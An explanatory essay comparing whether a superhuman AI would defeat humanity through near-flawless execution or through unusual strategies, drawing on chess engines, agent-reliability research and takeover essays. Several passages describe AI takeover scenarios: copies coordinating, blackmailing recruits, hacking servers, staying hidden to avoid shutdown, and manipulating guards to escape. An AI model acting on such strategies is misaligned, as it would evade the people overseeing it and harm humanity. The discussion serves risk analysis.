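# Would a superhuman AI win by flawless execution or by unusual strategies?

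## The question and where it came from

Computer programs beat the best human players at chess, Go and many other games, and many people who study artificial intelligence (AI) expect it to overtake humans at most other things too. They disagree about how it would win. Some expect a superhuman AI to follow plans that people already understand, but carry them out with far fewer errors, more speed and better coordination. Others expect it to win with plans that people had never thought of, or had thought of and dismissed. The disagreement matters most for predicting what a conflict would look like between humanity and artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could match or exceed people at nearly every kind of work.

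A short exchange in May 2023 on LessWrong, a discussion site about reasoning and AI risk, contrasted the two views. Christopher King (2023), in *The way AGI wins could look very stupid*, began from Vinge's principle, which says that we usually cannot predict exactly what a smarter agent will do, because if we could, we would be that smart ourselves. Many readers conclude that an AGI would win with some invention beyond human reach, such as nanorobots. King thought the history of game-playing programs suggested instead that what a superhuman program does is usually understandable and simply looks dumb. Chess computers valued the pieces roughly as players had in the 18th century, discovered no new openings and played ugly moves, but they still won.

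King gave the example of a phone call offering free mayonnaise. The person who answers follows a few simple steps and the next day is in a mayonnaise cult, breaking into an armory in Mexico. Humans could attempt this plan, but nobody does because it seems dumb and probably is. By contrast, if nanorobots offered a sensible route to world domination, some human group ought to be pursuing it already. King also argued that so many plans look dumb to humans that the AGI's plan is likely to be one of them, though no one can say in advance which. But most plans that look dumb really are dumb, so the conclusion depends on how many of the plans that work look dumb, which a count of all plans doesn't show.

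A commenter, p.b., replied that King was extrapolating a long way from one example, and that the example might not fit. Early chess engines (programs that play a board game and score positions) played ugly moves because of their limitations, but won anyway because humans could not out-calculate them. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi by playing against itself, plays beautiful games, and p.b. added that even standard engines no longer make moves that look dumb. p.b. wrote that if early computer chess holds a lesson about AGI, it is that the AGI would use less than brilliant strategies that work because of "flawless or at least vastly superhuman execution".

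King and p.b. agree that the AI would win but differ on what a human would see. King expects the AI's actions to seem pointless until they succeed, while p.b. expects the human to recognize the plan and still lose.

### Strategy and execution

A strategy is a player's plan for which goals to pursue, in what order and by what route. Execution is how accurately, quickly and consistently the player carries out that plan.

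Medicine makes the same distinction. Elder, Pallerla and Regan (2006), in *What do family physicians consider an error?*, collected 25 definitions of medical error. The most common one, which the US Institute of Medicine took from James Reason, includes errors of execution, when a planned action does not go as intended, and errors of planning, when the plan was wrong for the aim. A junior doctor interviewed for *Prescribing errors in a Brazilian teaching hospital* described an error of execution. The doctor confused nitroglycerin and nitroprusside, meaning to prescribe one but selecting the other. Both drugs widen blood vessels, their names are similar, and they were close together in the prescribing software's alphabetical list. If the doctor had instead misjudged the illness and carefully prescribed a drug that could not help, that would have been an error of planning.

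Darts offers a game example, and one with a mathematical form. Nieves-Rivera and Archibald (2024), in *Approximate Estimation of High-dimension Execution Skill for Dynamic Agents in Continuous Domains*, split a player into a part that picks a target and a part that tries to hit it. The second part adds a random error ε to the chosen target a, so the score the player can expect from aiming there is

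V(a, σ) = E[R(s, a + ε)]

where R is the reward for a dart that lands at a given spot in situation s, and σ describes how that player's errors scatter. Skill at decisions means choosing targets with a high V. Skill at execution means a small scatter. The formula also shows that the two are not independent. A steady player does well to aim at the treble 20, the highest-scoring spot on the board, but its neighbors are the 5 and the 1, and a wild thrower may score more by aiming somewhere safer.

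Nieves-Rivera and Archibald were working on the harder problem of estimating both skills when an observer sees where the darts land but not where the player aimed. Anyone who studies records of chess or Go games has a version of that problem, because the records list only the moves and they have to infer the plan behind them.

Chess makes the line between planning and execution harder to draw, because players almost never put a piece on the wrong square by accident. Execution in chess mostly means calculation, which is following a line of moves and replies without overlooking anything, and a ten-move calculation could be called either a plan or the execution of one. In *The Day That I Sensed a New Kind of Intelligence*, the world champion Garry Kasparov described a case from the first game of his February 1996 match with IBM's computer Deep Blue. The machine pushed a pawn to a square where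 he could easily take it, a move he called "wonderful and extremely human". He wrote that he might have offered the same pawn himself, on an instinct that Black's broken pawns and exposed king would make up for the loss later. He found out afterwards that Deep Blue had not sacrificed anything, because it had calculated every possibility up to the point, six moves on, where it won the pawn back.

So a human can reach by judgment the same move that a machine reaches by calculation, and no definition will classify every such case. A useful test is whether a strong human would have named the same goal. Kasparov would have, so Deep Blue's advantage in that position was in execution, because it had checked by calculation what he could only judge by intuition.

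### What counts as unusual

People call a plan unusual for at least three reasons, which are easy to run together.

A plan can be *new to experts*, meaning that none of them had considered it. Many readers of Vinge's principle expect an AGI to invent plans of this kind. A plan can *look bad to experts*, meaning that they have considered it, or something close to it, and rejected it. The mayonnaise cult is an extreme case. A plan can also be *opaque even after it works*, meaning that experts watch it succeed and study every step but still cannot explain why it succeeded. This happens with some of the longest wins in the exact tables that computers have compiled for chess endings.

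King predicts plans that look bad but that people can follow. p.b. denies that the plans will look dumb or incomprehensible. Neither says much about new plans that experts admire immediately, although p.b.'s remark about AlphaZero's beautiful games allows for them. Such a plan would count against King's prediction. It would also fit poorly with the idea that an AI wins with less than brilliant plans, so it matters whether a surprising plan in a given game looks bad or impresses experts immediately.

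Players' sense of which moves look bad also changes over time. An elite player quoted in ChessBase's *Machine creativity* described having to learn that many moves that had seemed ugly were very strong, and that many that had seemed strong were not. This complicates p.b.'s point that modern engines no longer play ugly moves. The engines may have improved, or human taste may have adapted to them, and the player's experience suggests that changing taste is at least part of the explanation.

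### Why the evidence comes from games

Programs have already beaten the best humans at games, in public and under fixed rules. Murray Campbell, who worked on Deep Blue, told Scientific American in *20 Years after Deep Blue* that chess made sense as a measuring stick because people associate it with strategy, foresight and logic, while its rules, moves and goal are well defined. Chess is also convenient for experiments, according to a University of Alberta article on the same history, because the space is fixed, the rules do not change, nothing is random and both sides know everything about the position. Researchers can also replay a game, score every move and compare it with centuries of human play. Few of these conditions hold in the rest of the world, which limits what games can prove about it.

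Interpreting that evidence requires some knowledge of how chess engines work. An engine searches through possible moves and evaluates the positions they lead to. According to the FAQ for Stockfish, the leading engine, the program tries each of its own moves, each reply, and each answer to that reply, then scores the position at the end of each line. It picks the move that leads to the best score, assuming the opponent always plays the strongest reply, and then repeats the process one half-move deeper. A search of every branch would stall at a depth of about eight to ten half-moves, because the starting position alone offers 20 moves and later positions usually offer more. Stockfish therefore discards most branches early and follows the promising ones much further. At a depth of 50 half-moves, version 15.1 examined on average only about 1.5 moves at each step. Because it discards so many branches,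 it sometimes misses a short checkmate that an exhaustive search would have found.

In Deep Blue's day, people wrote the rules for evaluation, or scoring positions, by hand. Stockfish also long used a formula that experts built from chess concepts and then tuned. In August 2020, as *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* describes, the Stockfish project added a neural network trained on millions of positions that a moderately deep search had already evaluated. According to the Chessprogramming wiki, Stockfish 16 removed the handwritten formula altogether on June 30, 2023, seven weeks after King's post. King's remark about 18th-century piece values therefore fits the older engines much better than the strongest engine of the time. Stockfish's scores still come in units called pawns, but an advantage of 1.0 now means a 50% chance of winning against an equally strong opponent and depends much less on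 counting material.

Elo ratings measure the strength of players from their results. Only the gap between two ratings from the same pool of players is meaningful, so an engine's 4000 on a computer list is not 4000 on the human scale. In the standard formula, a player who is D points ahead can expect a share of 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)) of the points, with a draw worth half a point. That share is about 64% for a lead of 100 points and about 91% for a lead of 400. Draws also shrink the gaps. The Stockfish developers give the example of a match with 19 wins, 2 losses and 79 draws, which is a convincing victory but a lead of only about 60 points. They consider it almost impossible to place their engine on the human scale, since some human would first have to get a handful of draws and wins against it.

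AlphaZero and its descendants add self-play, in which a program improves by playing against copies of itself. For each position, a neural network estimates how likely each possible move is and who will win. A search uses both estimates to explore the most likely continuations, and the moves it visits most often are usually better than the network's first guesses. Training then moves the network's move probabilities toward the search's choices and its predictions of the winner toward the actual results of the games. The improved network plays the next round. The program starts with only the rules, so human games don't steer it toward human plans, though it may still arrive at them.

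### Superhuman play and perfect play

Superhuman play reliably beats the best humans, whereas perfect play never turns a won position into a draw or a loss, or a drawn position into a loss. Perfect play exists as a standard even for games that nobody has solved. Claude Shannon noted in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* that chess has no chance element and that both players can see the whole position, so every position must be a forced win for White, a forced win for Black or a draw.

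In *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games*, Kong, Ram and Yu (2026) measured the gap between strong and perfect play in Connect Four and Chomp, two games small enough for an exact solver to evaluate every move. In Chomp, players take turns picking a square on a rectangular grid and removing it along with everything below it and to its right, and whoever takes the poisoned top-left corner loses. They trained some agents by ordinary self-play and others with extra hints from the solver about the best moves, then checked 60 full games for each agent in each setting.

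| Game | Self-play only: moves matching the solver | Self-play only: games with no mismatch | With solver hints: moves matching the solver | With solver hints: games with no mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connect Four | 78.5% | 0 of 60 | 84.9% | 0 of 60 |
| Chomp, 9×10 | 60.9% | 0 of 60 | 94.8% | 34 of 60 |
| Chomp, 10×11 | 47.4% | 0 of 60 | 100% | 60 of 60 |

In one Connect Four game, the agent trained by self-play alone opened in a column next to the edge, which lets the opponent force a win. It could have forced a win itself by opening in the center column. Even the agent with a perfect record on the larger Chomp board matched the solver on only 29 of 35 positions reached by random moves, positions that its own good play might never have led to.

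Kong and colleagues point to a weakness in self-play that helps explain such errors. A program learns by playing an opponent that has the same blind spots and often fails to punish its mistakes. In Connect Four, the self-play agent won from 117 of the 814 positions that the solver counted as lost for it. The agent then learns to rate those positions as good.

The solver's score for Connect Four ranks a quick win above a slow one, so some of the mismatches delay a win without changing the result. The agents were also small, with about 14,000 training games for Connect Four, and Kong and colleagues tested them against solvers but not against people. The experiment shows that self-play can produce strong but imperfect play, though it does not show that a program which has beaten the best humans still makes mistakes.

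Other evidence shows that superhuman game programs still make mistakes. Stockfish 18, released in January 2026, is stronger than any human even on old hardware. Its successor, Stockfish 19, gained up to 44 Elo points on it and won more than three times as many game pairs as it lost. In a game pair, two engines play the same opening twice and swap colors in between. A perfect player could never lose a pair, but Stockfish 18 lost many. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an opponent that beat KataGo, a superhuman Go program, in more than 97% of games. The opponent did not play Go well, but it lured KataGo into serious blunders, and human experts learned to do the same without a computer's help. Of p.b.'s two phrases, "vastly superhuman" therefore describes the execution of the best game programs better than "flawless" does.

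## The case for flawless execution

If p.b. is right, an AI could beat humanity with a plan people already understand, by making far fewer mistakes than they would. The best support for this view is simple arithmetic about long plans.

### The arithmetic of long plans

Suppose a plan has n steps, each step succeeds with probability p regardless of the others, and a single failed step ruins the plan. The whole plan then succeeds with probability p^n. With 100 steps, that is about 37% if each step succeeds 99% of the time, and about 90% if each succeeds 99.9% of the time. Making a tenth as many errors turns a plan that usually fails into a fairly reliable one, without any new idea.

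| Steps in the plan | 99% success per step | 99.9% per step | 99.99% per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 99% | 99.9% |
| 100 | 37% | 90% | 99% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 37% | 90% |

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turned the formula around to find the longest task that a system can finish with a chosen success rate s:

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

A model that gets each step right 99% of the time has an even chance of completing about 69 steps without an error. At 99.9% accuracy, it has the same chance of completing about 693. Halving the error rate roughly doubles the number of steps, but a rise from 99% to 99.5% would look negligible on a test of single steps. Sinha and colleagues therefore think that short tests understate progress.

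Real tasks do not come divided into equal steps, but their length can be measured by the time a person needs to complete them. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, timed people on a set of mostly software tasks and recorded how often AI agents, which work through many steps on their own, completed the same tasks. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that the results roughly fitted a constant chance of failure for each minute a person would need. Under this model, each agent has a half-life, which is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. An agent with a half-life of one day has a 25% chance of completing a two-day task, and it reaches 99% only on tasks about one-seventieth of a day long.

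### Where the formula fails

The formula assumes that the error rate stays constant. Ord dropped that assumption for AI agents in February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, after Gus Hamilton fitted METR's data with a more flexible curve. In that curve, the failure rate stays constant during a task if a number k is 1, and falls if k is below 1. Hamilton estimated k at about 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people. A falling rate helps on very long tasks but makes very high reliability harder to reach. With k at 0.6, an agent that completes eight-hour tasks half the time would reach 99% only on tasks of about 25 seconds, compared with about seven minutes under a constant rate. METR's own curve fits the data slightly better and gives a task length for 99% success 20 times longer than Hamilton's, so Ord called such figures "deeply uncertain".

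The falling failure rate may not describe what happens within a task. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, showed that a mixture of easy and hard tasks, each with its own constant failure rate, can produce the same curve, because the attempts that last longest are mostly at easy tasks. Zhao then tested whether a step stays equally hard when the task around it grows. Qwen3-8B, a small language model, worked through chains of simple arithmetic in which each result fed into the next. It got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the chain ended there, but in only 573 of 800 when the same chain continued to step 48. A follow-up experiment traced most of the drop to the longer lists of numbers in the prompt. Plugging a value of p measured on short tasks into the formula will therefore overestimate how well a model does on long ones.

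Errors also cluster. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) reports that language models made errors on 3.1% of the steps that followed a correct step and 8.9% of those that followed a wrong one. This matters when a model can repair its errors, because it has to repair one when it is most likely to make another. It makes no difference if the first error ruins the task.

Recovery from errors affects this calculation most. If an agent makes errors at a rate q and repairs a share r of them in time, its effective error rate is q(1 − r). An agent that errs on 1% of steps and repairs nine errors in ten does as well as one that errs on 0.1% and repairs none. *When to Intervene?* (2026) covers 727 runs in which AI agents made errors. The agents completed the task in 60.0% of the runs where they recovered from every error, compared with 18.0% where they recovered from only some and 20.6% where they recovered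 from none. Easy tasks probably make both recovery and success more likely, so recovery may not explain the whole gap.

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, built error correction into every step. Their task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and never puts a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks it takes 1,048,575 moves. For each move, they gave a small language model, GPT-4.1 mini, the current position, the previous move and a strategy, the one that language models most often suggest for this puzzle. They threw out answers that were too long or badly formatted, and kept asking until one answer was three votes ahead of every other. If the right answer has probability p and competes with a single wrong one, a required lead of k votes selects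 the right one with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

A system that makes one error per thousand moves has practically no chance of getting through a million moves if its errors go uncorrected. Voting on each move until one option leads by three votes raises the chance to about 99.9%, provided that the errors are independent. The actual run finished without a single error.

### Games that the sloppier player loses

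An AI may not need to be near perfect to win a conflict, because it only has to make fewer mistakes than its opponents. Simon Ramo, a scientist and self-described mediocre tennis player, wrote a book about winning this way. Sports Illustrated's *If you must be mediocre at tennis* (1970) summarized his argument that professionals and ordinary players play two distinct games, and that it is ridiculous for an ordinary player to rush the net and smash the first serve. Ramo recommended a slower serve, the "micro-cannonball", which usually lands in the box and which ordinary opponents tend to hit into the net.

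Charles Ellis, president of the firm Greenwich Associates, applied the idea to investing in 1975. His article *The Loser's Game* (reprinted in 1995) defines a loser's game as one that a player wins by avoiding mistakes rather than by positive achievement, and argues that professional money management had become such a game. Visible Investing's *Charlie Ellis On Playing "The Loser's Game"* (2007) recounts that 85% of institutional investors had done worse than the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, over the decade before Ellis's article. Ellis blamed this on the institutions' dominance of the market, which meant that each competed mainly with others like itself.

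The winner need not be perfect. Suppose the first player to slip loses the point, and one player slips on 1% of turns while the other slips on 0.1%. The steadier player wins about 91% of the points and almost every match of many points.

Chess is strictly a loser's game, meaning one decided by the loser's mistakes, because only a mistake can change the result that perfect play would give. But by that standard, overlooking a brilliant new plan is also a mistake, so being a loser's game doesn't by itself favor execution over strategy. It supports the case for flawless execution only if the decisive errors are ones the player would recognize immediately, such as hitting a ball into the net or leaving a piece where the opponent can take it for free.

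Ramo's advice was also meant for amateurs playing other amateurs. Against a professional, a safe serve would not be enough. So the analogy works best if people would defend themselves against an AI about as well as amateurs play tennis. In some areas, such as computer security, they might. Holden Karnofsky, whose argument about AI takeover appears below, suspects that most computer systems have weak points and that an attacker needs only moderate skill to discover plenty of them.

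### Where the advantage would come from

A machine could execute a plan better than people through accuracy, speed, consistency or coordination, and it could have some of these advantages without the others.

Accuracy means making fewer or smaller errors at each step, even when there is plenty of time. In Go, researchers can measure human players' accuracy by comparing each move with a strong program's choice.

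Under time pressure, a faster player can beat a more accurate one, and speed can also improve accuracy. Meyerson and colleagues needed at least three answers for each of a million moves, which no human team could have produced in a reasonable time. Because speed and accuracy are easily confused, some researchers run handicap tests, which limit an AI to human speed or accuracy to see whether it still wins.

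Consistency means performing the thousandth step as well as the first. It may be the least secure of a language model's advantages over people. Programs don't get tired or bored, which should make consistency their safest advantage, but a language model's accuracy often falls during a long task for other reasons. Sinha and colleagues point out that people usually get better at a task with practice.

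Karnofsky (2022) argued in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, an essay on the blog Cold Takes, that many copies of an AI could defeat humanity by coordinating. Other writers, such as the philosopher Nick Bostrom, had described AIs with "cognitive superpowers" that could out-plan and out-invent humanity. Karnofsky took that danger seriously but argued that AIs could win without such powers. He assumed only that an AI could do roughly what a person can do when working remotely from a computer.

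Training such a system would take far more computing power than running it, so whoever trained it could already run a great many copies. Karnofsky, using a report by Ajeya Cotra, estimated that if the system arrived around 2036, there could be several hundred million copies, each running for about a year. That is more than 100 times the personnel of the US armed forces, including reserves, and roughly 5–10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could add to their number by earning money to rent more hardware and by working out how to use it more efficiently.

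Karnofsky expects the AIs to use mostly familiar methods. They might trade on financial markets, recruit human allies with promises or blackmail, break into company servers and acquire property where nobody could switch them off. Human groups already do all of these things, but none has hundreds of millions of skilled members who share one goal. He compares the AIs to a huge population of skilled humans on another planet who are trying to bring down our civilization using only the internet.

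Karnofsky assumes the shared goal in this essay, asking readers to suppose that "for some weird reason" people keep building AIs that work together against them. He answers the objection that other AIs would defend humanity by saying that this would not help if the AIs' goals differed from people's and the AIs were willing to cooperate with one another. Even if he is right, the number of copies overstates their strength. A hundred million copies of one system can divide up the work, but they have the same blind spots and cannot correct a mistake that all of them make.

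### Experiments that supply the plan

When an AI fails at a long task, the cause could be a bad plan, missing knowledge or poor execution. Sinha and colleagues tested execution alone by giving each model the plan and the knowledge it needed. The knowledge was in a dictionary that matched common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. They supplied the plan by naming a word on every turn, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total. They tested open models with between 4 billion and 32 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted in training) and told them to answer without writing out any reasoning.

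All but the two smallest models got the first turn right almost every time. Yet within 15 turns even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had made an error in more than half of its runs. A model with a constant accuracy of 99% per turn would have taken 69 turns to fail that often. Larger models went much longer without an error than smaller ones, although the task required no extra knowledge, so greater size seems to have improved execution itself.

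Accuracy also fell from turn to turn. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the record of each model's earlier answers to contain a chosen share of errors and measured its accuracy on turn 100. With an error-free record, models with more than 200 billion parameters were still almost perfect, but accuracy fell as the share of errors rose. They call this effect self-conditioning and suggest that it arises because models learn to produce the most likely continuation of a text, which for a text full of errors is another error. Making the models larger did not help, but Qwen3 models trained to reason in writing before each answer were just as accurate on turn 100 even when every earlier answer was wrong.

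Written reasoning also let models handle more steps in a single turn. Without it, even models with hundreds of billions of parameters could not reliably add more than about six numbers. Among the reasoning models of 2025, GPT-5 could add 2,176 numbers with at least 80% accuracy, compared with 432 for Claude Sonnet 4, 384 for Grok 4 and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If every step was equally hard, GPT-5 made about one error in 10,000 steps and Claude Sonnet 4 about one in 1,900, a difference that most tests of single steps would not detect.

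Several papers from 2026 support the idea that models can fail at execution even when they have the right method. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) gave language models an explicit algorithm for the Towers of Hanoi and labeled the disks in random order so that memorized solutions would be useless. The models still failed more often as the number of moves grew, and the failures matched what accumulating small random errors would produce. *LEAD* (2026) identifies isolating each reasoning step as the main source of reliability on long tasks, which fits Meyerson and colleagues' success with one move at a time. Their use of voting on every move may also matter. Sinha and colleagues saw only marginal gains from majority voting, but each vote in their single-turn task covered a long calculation.

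How fast a model fails depends on what each step involves. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), models could maintain a counter that only ever added 1, and they did far better at this than at Sinha and colleagues' running sum. Much newer systems still have trouble with more demanding steps. On *ExeWorldBench* (2026), a test of writing code that simulates 3D worlds, GPT-6 Astra scored about one-fifth as high on 13-step tasks as on short ones, although its score fell less when it worked through the coding tool Codex CLI.

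These results don't show that poor execution is the usual cause of failure when an AI has to find its own plan. *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (2026) attributes many failures on long tasks to short-sighted early choices, from which agents rarely recovered. Making the agents look further ahead before choosing reduced the problem substantially. Sinha and colleagues also consider success on their own task necessary but not sufficient for success on long real-world tasks.

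*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), METR's latest update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, gives some idea of where AI is strongest now. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models are still improving rapidly on some tasks but are weaker at tasks that require judgment than at coding. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful. This pattern resembles p.b.'s AI, which is better at carrying out work than at deciding what work to do, but only loosely, because a task with a checkable answer, such as a mathematical proof, may still require a new idea.

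### Whether fewer errors means deeper understanding

Someone who favors the case for unusual strategies could object that making fewer errors and having better ideas are not really separate advantages. A chess player who stops blundering has usually learned something about chess. If an AI errs less because it understands more, calling its advantage "execution" hides the role of that understanding.

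The million-step run is the best counterexample, because voting greatly cut the error rate per move without improving the model's understanding of the puzzle. The method also suggests a way to tell slips from misunderstandings. Other copies of the system will usually outvote a random slip, but if the error comes from a misunderstanding, most copies will agree on the wrong answer, and adding votes will make that answer more certain to win. The Go program KataGo's blunders look like misunderstandings, since people have learned to provoke them repeatedly.

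But voting of this kind requires someone to divide the task into small steps first. Meyerson and colleagues took those steps as given, and their method requires the right answer to be the most likely one at every step. *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (2026), a mathematical analysis of how well a model can carry out a supplied plan, also leaves open whether the model could find a valid plan itself. Outside puzzles, the steps are rarely so clear. For a negotiator, executing a plan includes noticing when the other side is losing patience, which takes a good understanding of people. The objection is largely right for work like this, and even a "less than brilliant" plan might take great skill to carry out.

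### Why a more capable AI would still make mistakes

Another objection is that a superhuman AI's execution may not be flawless. A more capable AI makes fewer mistakes on any given task, but people will also give it harder tasks, and it may choose harder ones itself. If its accuracy rises from 99% to 99.9% per step while its plans grow from 100 steps to 1,000, its chance of completing a plan without a mistake stays at about 37%. METR has already had to add much longer tasks to its tests to keep up with new models. Even a superintelligent AI would therefore make mistakes near the limit of its abilities, and taking over the world against human resistance could well be near that limit for the first AI able to attempt it.

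An AI could respond by waiting until the task was well within its abilities. The AIs in Karnofsky's scenario mostly behave until they see a chance to act together. But waiting is also risky, because people might improve their defenses in the meantime or replace the AI with a newer system.

How much a mistake matters depends on whether the AI could recover from it. A bad trade or a failed attempt to recruit an ally would set it back only a little. Early discovery could defeat it entirely because, as Karnofsky acknowledges, people could still attack or shut down the few places where most of the servers were. While a plan depends on secrecy, the p^n formula applies almost exactly, and one error in a hundred steps would probably be fatal. Once the AI no longer needs to hide and can survive a setback, it only has to make fewer serious mistakes than its opponents. So p.b.'s "vastly superhuman"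 execution might be enough for an open conflict, but the secret preparations would need to be much closer to flawless.

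## The case for unusual strategies

The best-known argument for expecting unusual strategies comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. He starts from chess, where a weaker player can predict that a stronger one will win without being able to predict the exact moves. In a more complicated setting, the winning option may be one that the weaker side never considered, and they may not understand why it would work even after seeing it.

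### Unpredictable moves, predictable results

Vinge's principle is named after Vernor Vinge, a science-fiction writer who found that he could not write about minds greater than his own. When he once tried a story of this kind, the editor John Campbell's rejection letter began, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else," according to *Vingean uncertainty* on Arbital, a reference site that carries many of Yudkowsky's ideas. Arbital applies the principle to Deep Blue, arguing that anyone who could predict the chess computer's moves could play as well as it did. *Unpredictability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2019) presents the unpredictability of smarter systems as a formal impossibility result. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* limits the claim to settings too complicated for perfect play.

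The result of a contest is easier to predict than the moves. In *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky imagines Kasparov playing a weaker grandmaster, Mr. G. Yudkowsky plays too poorly to tell the two apart by their moves, so he can only guess that either player will make the move that looks best to him. He still expects Kasparov to win, and his belief that Kasparov is the better player consists of that expectation.

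A thought experiment on Arbital shows how surprise fits in. An observer gives a probability to each move that Deep Blue might make, and a second program, RandomBlue, draws its moves at random with exactly those probabilities. The observer's forecast of the next move is then the same for both programs. But suppose Deep Blue plays an unlikely move z instead of the expected move x. Deep Blue must have calculated that

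EU(z) > EU(x)

where EU is the expected chance of winning, so z is probably better than the observer thought. When RandomBlue plays an unlikely move, the move is probably just bad. A reader of Yudkowsky's post *Expected Creative Surprises* noted that an opponent who moves at random is surprising too, and that each surprise makes you more confident of beating it. A strange move is therefore evidence of a good plan only if there is already reason to think the player is strong.

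A plan can be ordinary even when its steps are unpredictable. In Yudkowsky's example, a friend drives him to the airport through a city Yudkowsky doesn't know. He can't predict any of the turns, but driving to the airport is an ordinary plan. Most of the individual moves in a game can also be unsurprising. An observer who predicts each move with 90% accuracy has only about a 1.5% chance of predicting 40 in a row, so a game can be unpredictable as a whole even when the observer expected nearly every move.

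A reader's comment under *Vinge's Principle* points out that a person with pen, paper and enough time could work through all of Deep Blue's calculations and predict its moves exactly, so people lack only speed. Arbital's entry allows for this by ruling out machine aid, but the comment shows why p.b. could accept the argument so far, since an AI that wins by calculating faster is just as hard to predict as one that wins with new ideas.

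### Options that nobody considered

Yudkowsky's next claim does favor unusual strategies. In *Cognitive uncontainability*, Yudkowsky (2015) calls an agent *cognitively uncontainable* in a domain when people cannot hold all its possible strategies in their minds or make sharp predictions about what it can and cannot do. For a novice, a strong chess engine is uncontainable on the board but easily containable in the wider world, because the novice knows that it won't reach out and knock over the board.

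Even a perfect tic-tac-toe program can only draw against a person who knows the basic strategies. This holds only while the program is confined to the nine squares. If it could use its transistors as a radio, get onto the internet and offer a bystander $20,000 to punch its opponent, it would have options that no analysis of tic-tac-toe covers.

A domain is *rich* for people if it has too many irregular options for them to search and if its known rules don't let them set firm limits on what someone could achieve in it. The usual spectrum runs from tic-tac-toe, chess and Go as purely logical games to tic-tac-toe in the real world, the human brain, the internet and the real world as a whole. Real-world tic-tac-toe ranks above Go because the opponent and the room are now part of the game. Someone who wants to win a real game of chess can bribe the opponent, drug them, swap pieces when they look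 away or sabotage the cameras so that the opponent seems to have cheated. None of these tricks is new, but nobody can show that the list is complete.

One reason to expect the best option to be among those that people missed is that there are so many of them. Yudkowsky (2016) argues in *Eliezer Yudkowsky on AlphaGo's Wins* that the best solution to many optimization problems also lies at an extreme corner of the space of possibilities. Human solutions tend to share features that usually accompany success but aren't necessary for it, and a stronger optimizer drops them. His example is the Go program AlphaGo, which chose moves without regard to its margin of victory.

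An AI might also be uncontainable but less competent than people. Yudkowsky points out that this can happen when it searches among possible strategies that people find hard to handle. He thinks most stories of AI systems doing surprising things, such as exploiting loopholes in their tasks, can be viewed this way. If so, odd behavior by today's systems is weak evidence about how a superhuman one would win.

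### Plans that people would not recognize

In the strong form of uncontainability, people would not recognize the winning plan even if they saw it. Yudkowsky imagines someone in the 11th century who wants to know how people in the 21st century cool their houses. This person has enough computing power to examine a vast number of proposals but only 11th-century knowledge to judge them. Running water through the house and letting it evaporate might seem promising, by analogy with sweat. The diagram of an air conditioner would look like random lines, and the person would think, "Well that looks stupid," because they would not know how pressure affects heat.

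Like King's mayonnaise cult, the air conditioner plan looks bad to experts, but it looks bad because they don't know how pressure relates to temperature. The 11th-century reader could understand the plan once someone explained that relation, but no teacher could make a chimpanzee understand it. Supporters of the strong form don't settle whether humans facing a superintelligence would be more like the reader or the chimpanzee.

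The difference may not matter much to an opponent in a conflict, because the AI would have no reason to explain its plan in advance. It matters more for predicting how the plan would look in hindsight. If people lacked only facts, historians could later explain the loss.

The main argument for the strong form is historical. People in the 10th century had the same brains as people in the 20th but could not have recognized many 20th-century solutions. It would be a remarkable coincidence if the present generation were the first to know every fact that matters. An essay on the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2025) makes a similar argument about a chimpanzee, which might feel safe from humans in a tree because it could never predict arrows, ladders, chainsaws or helicopters.

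But in some well-understood domains, there are limits to what intelligence can achieve. No agent, however smart, will turn lead into gold with ordinary chemical reactions. The Effective Altruism Forum essay *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* suggests that any technology a superintelligence built to produce or transmit power would probably be something humans had at least considered, such as fusion plants or superconducting lines.

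The strong form is therefore more plausible for some domains than for others. Yudkowsky's example of a complicated, poorly understood domain is the brain of a person guarding an AI trying to escape. Manipulating people requires no new physics, and past discoveries about human psychology have often been surprising.

*Intelligence Is Not Magic, But Your Threshold For "Magic" Is Pretty Low* uses human experts to make a more modest case. Trevor Rainbolt, who identifies where photographs were taken, correctly identified a picture of nothing but blue sky as taken in Indonesia. To most people that looks like magic, but he did what anyone would have thought to do, which was look at the picture for clues, and he was far better at it. If an AI's feats looked impossible in the same way, p.b.'s account would fit them better than Yudkowsky's.

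### Why human plans come in parts

Thomas Griffiths, a psychologist and computer scientist at Princeton, gives a different reason to expect plans that people cannot follow. In *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations* (2020), he traces much of human intelligence to three limits: people have limited time to learn, one brain each to compute with, and no way to copy its contents into another.

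In Griffiths's account, people break problems into subgoals because they don't have the computing power to plan all the way to the end. An agent with enough computing power could plan that far, and its individual actions might then serve no goal that an observer could identify. He thinks this is why Go experts have described some programs' play as alien. The programs choose each move for a small expected advantage many moves later.

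His other example is the Rubik's cube. Any scrambled cube can be solved in at most 20 moves, but Griffiths describes the shortest solutions as entries in a gigantic lookup table with little structure behind them. The fastest human solvers use about 50 moves, but a short booklet can explain their method. They memorize a few dozen to a few hundred sequences and work through intermediate goals, such as completing one side.

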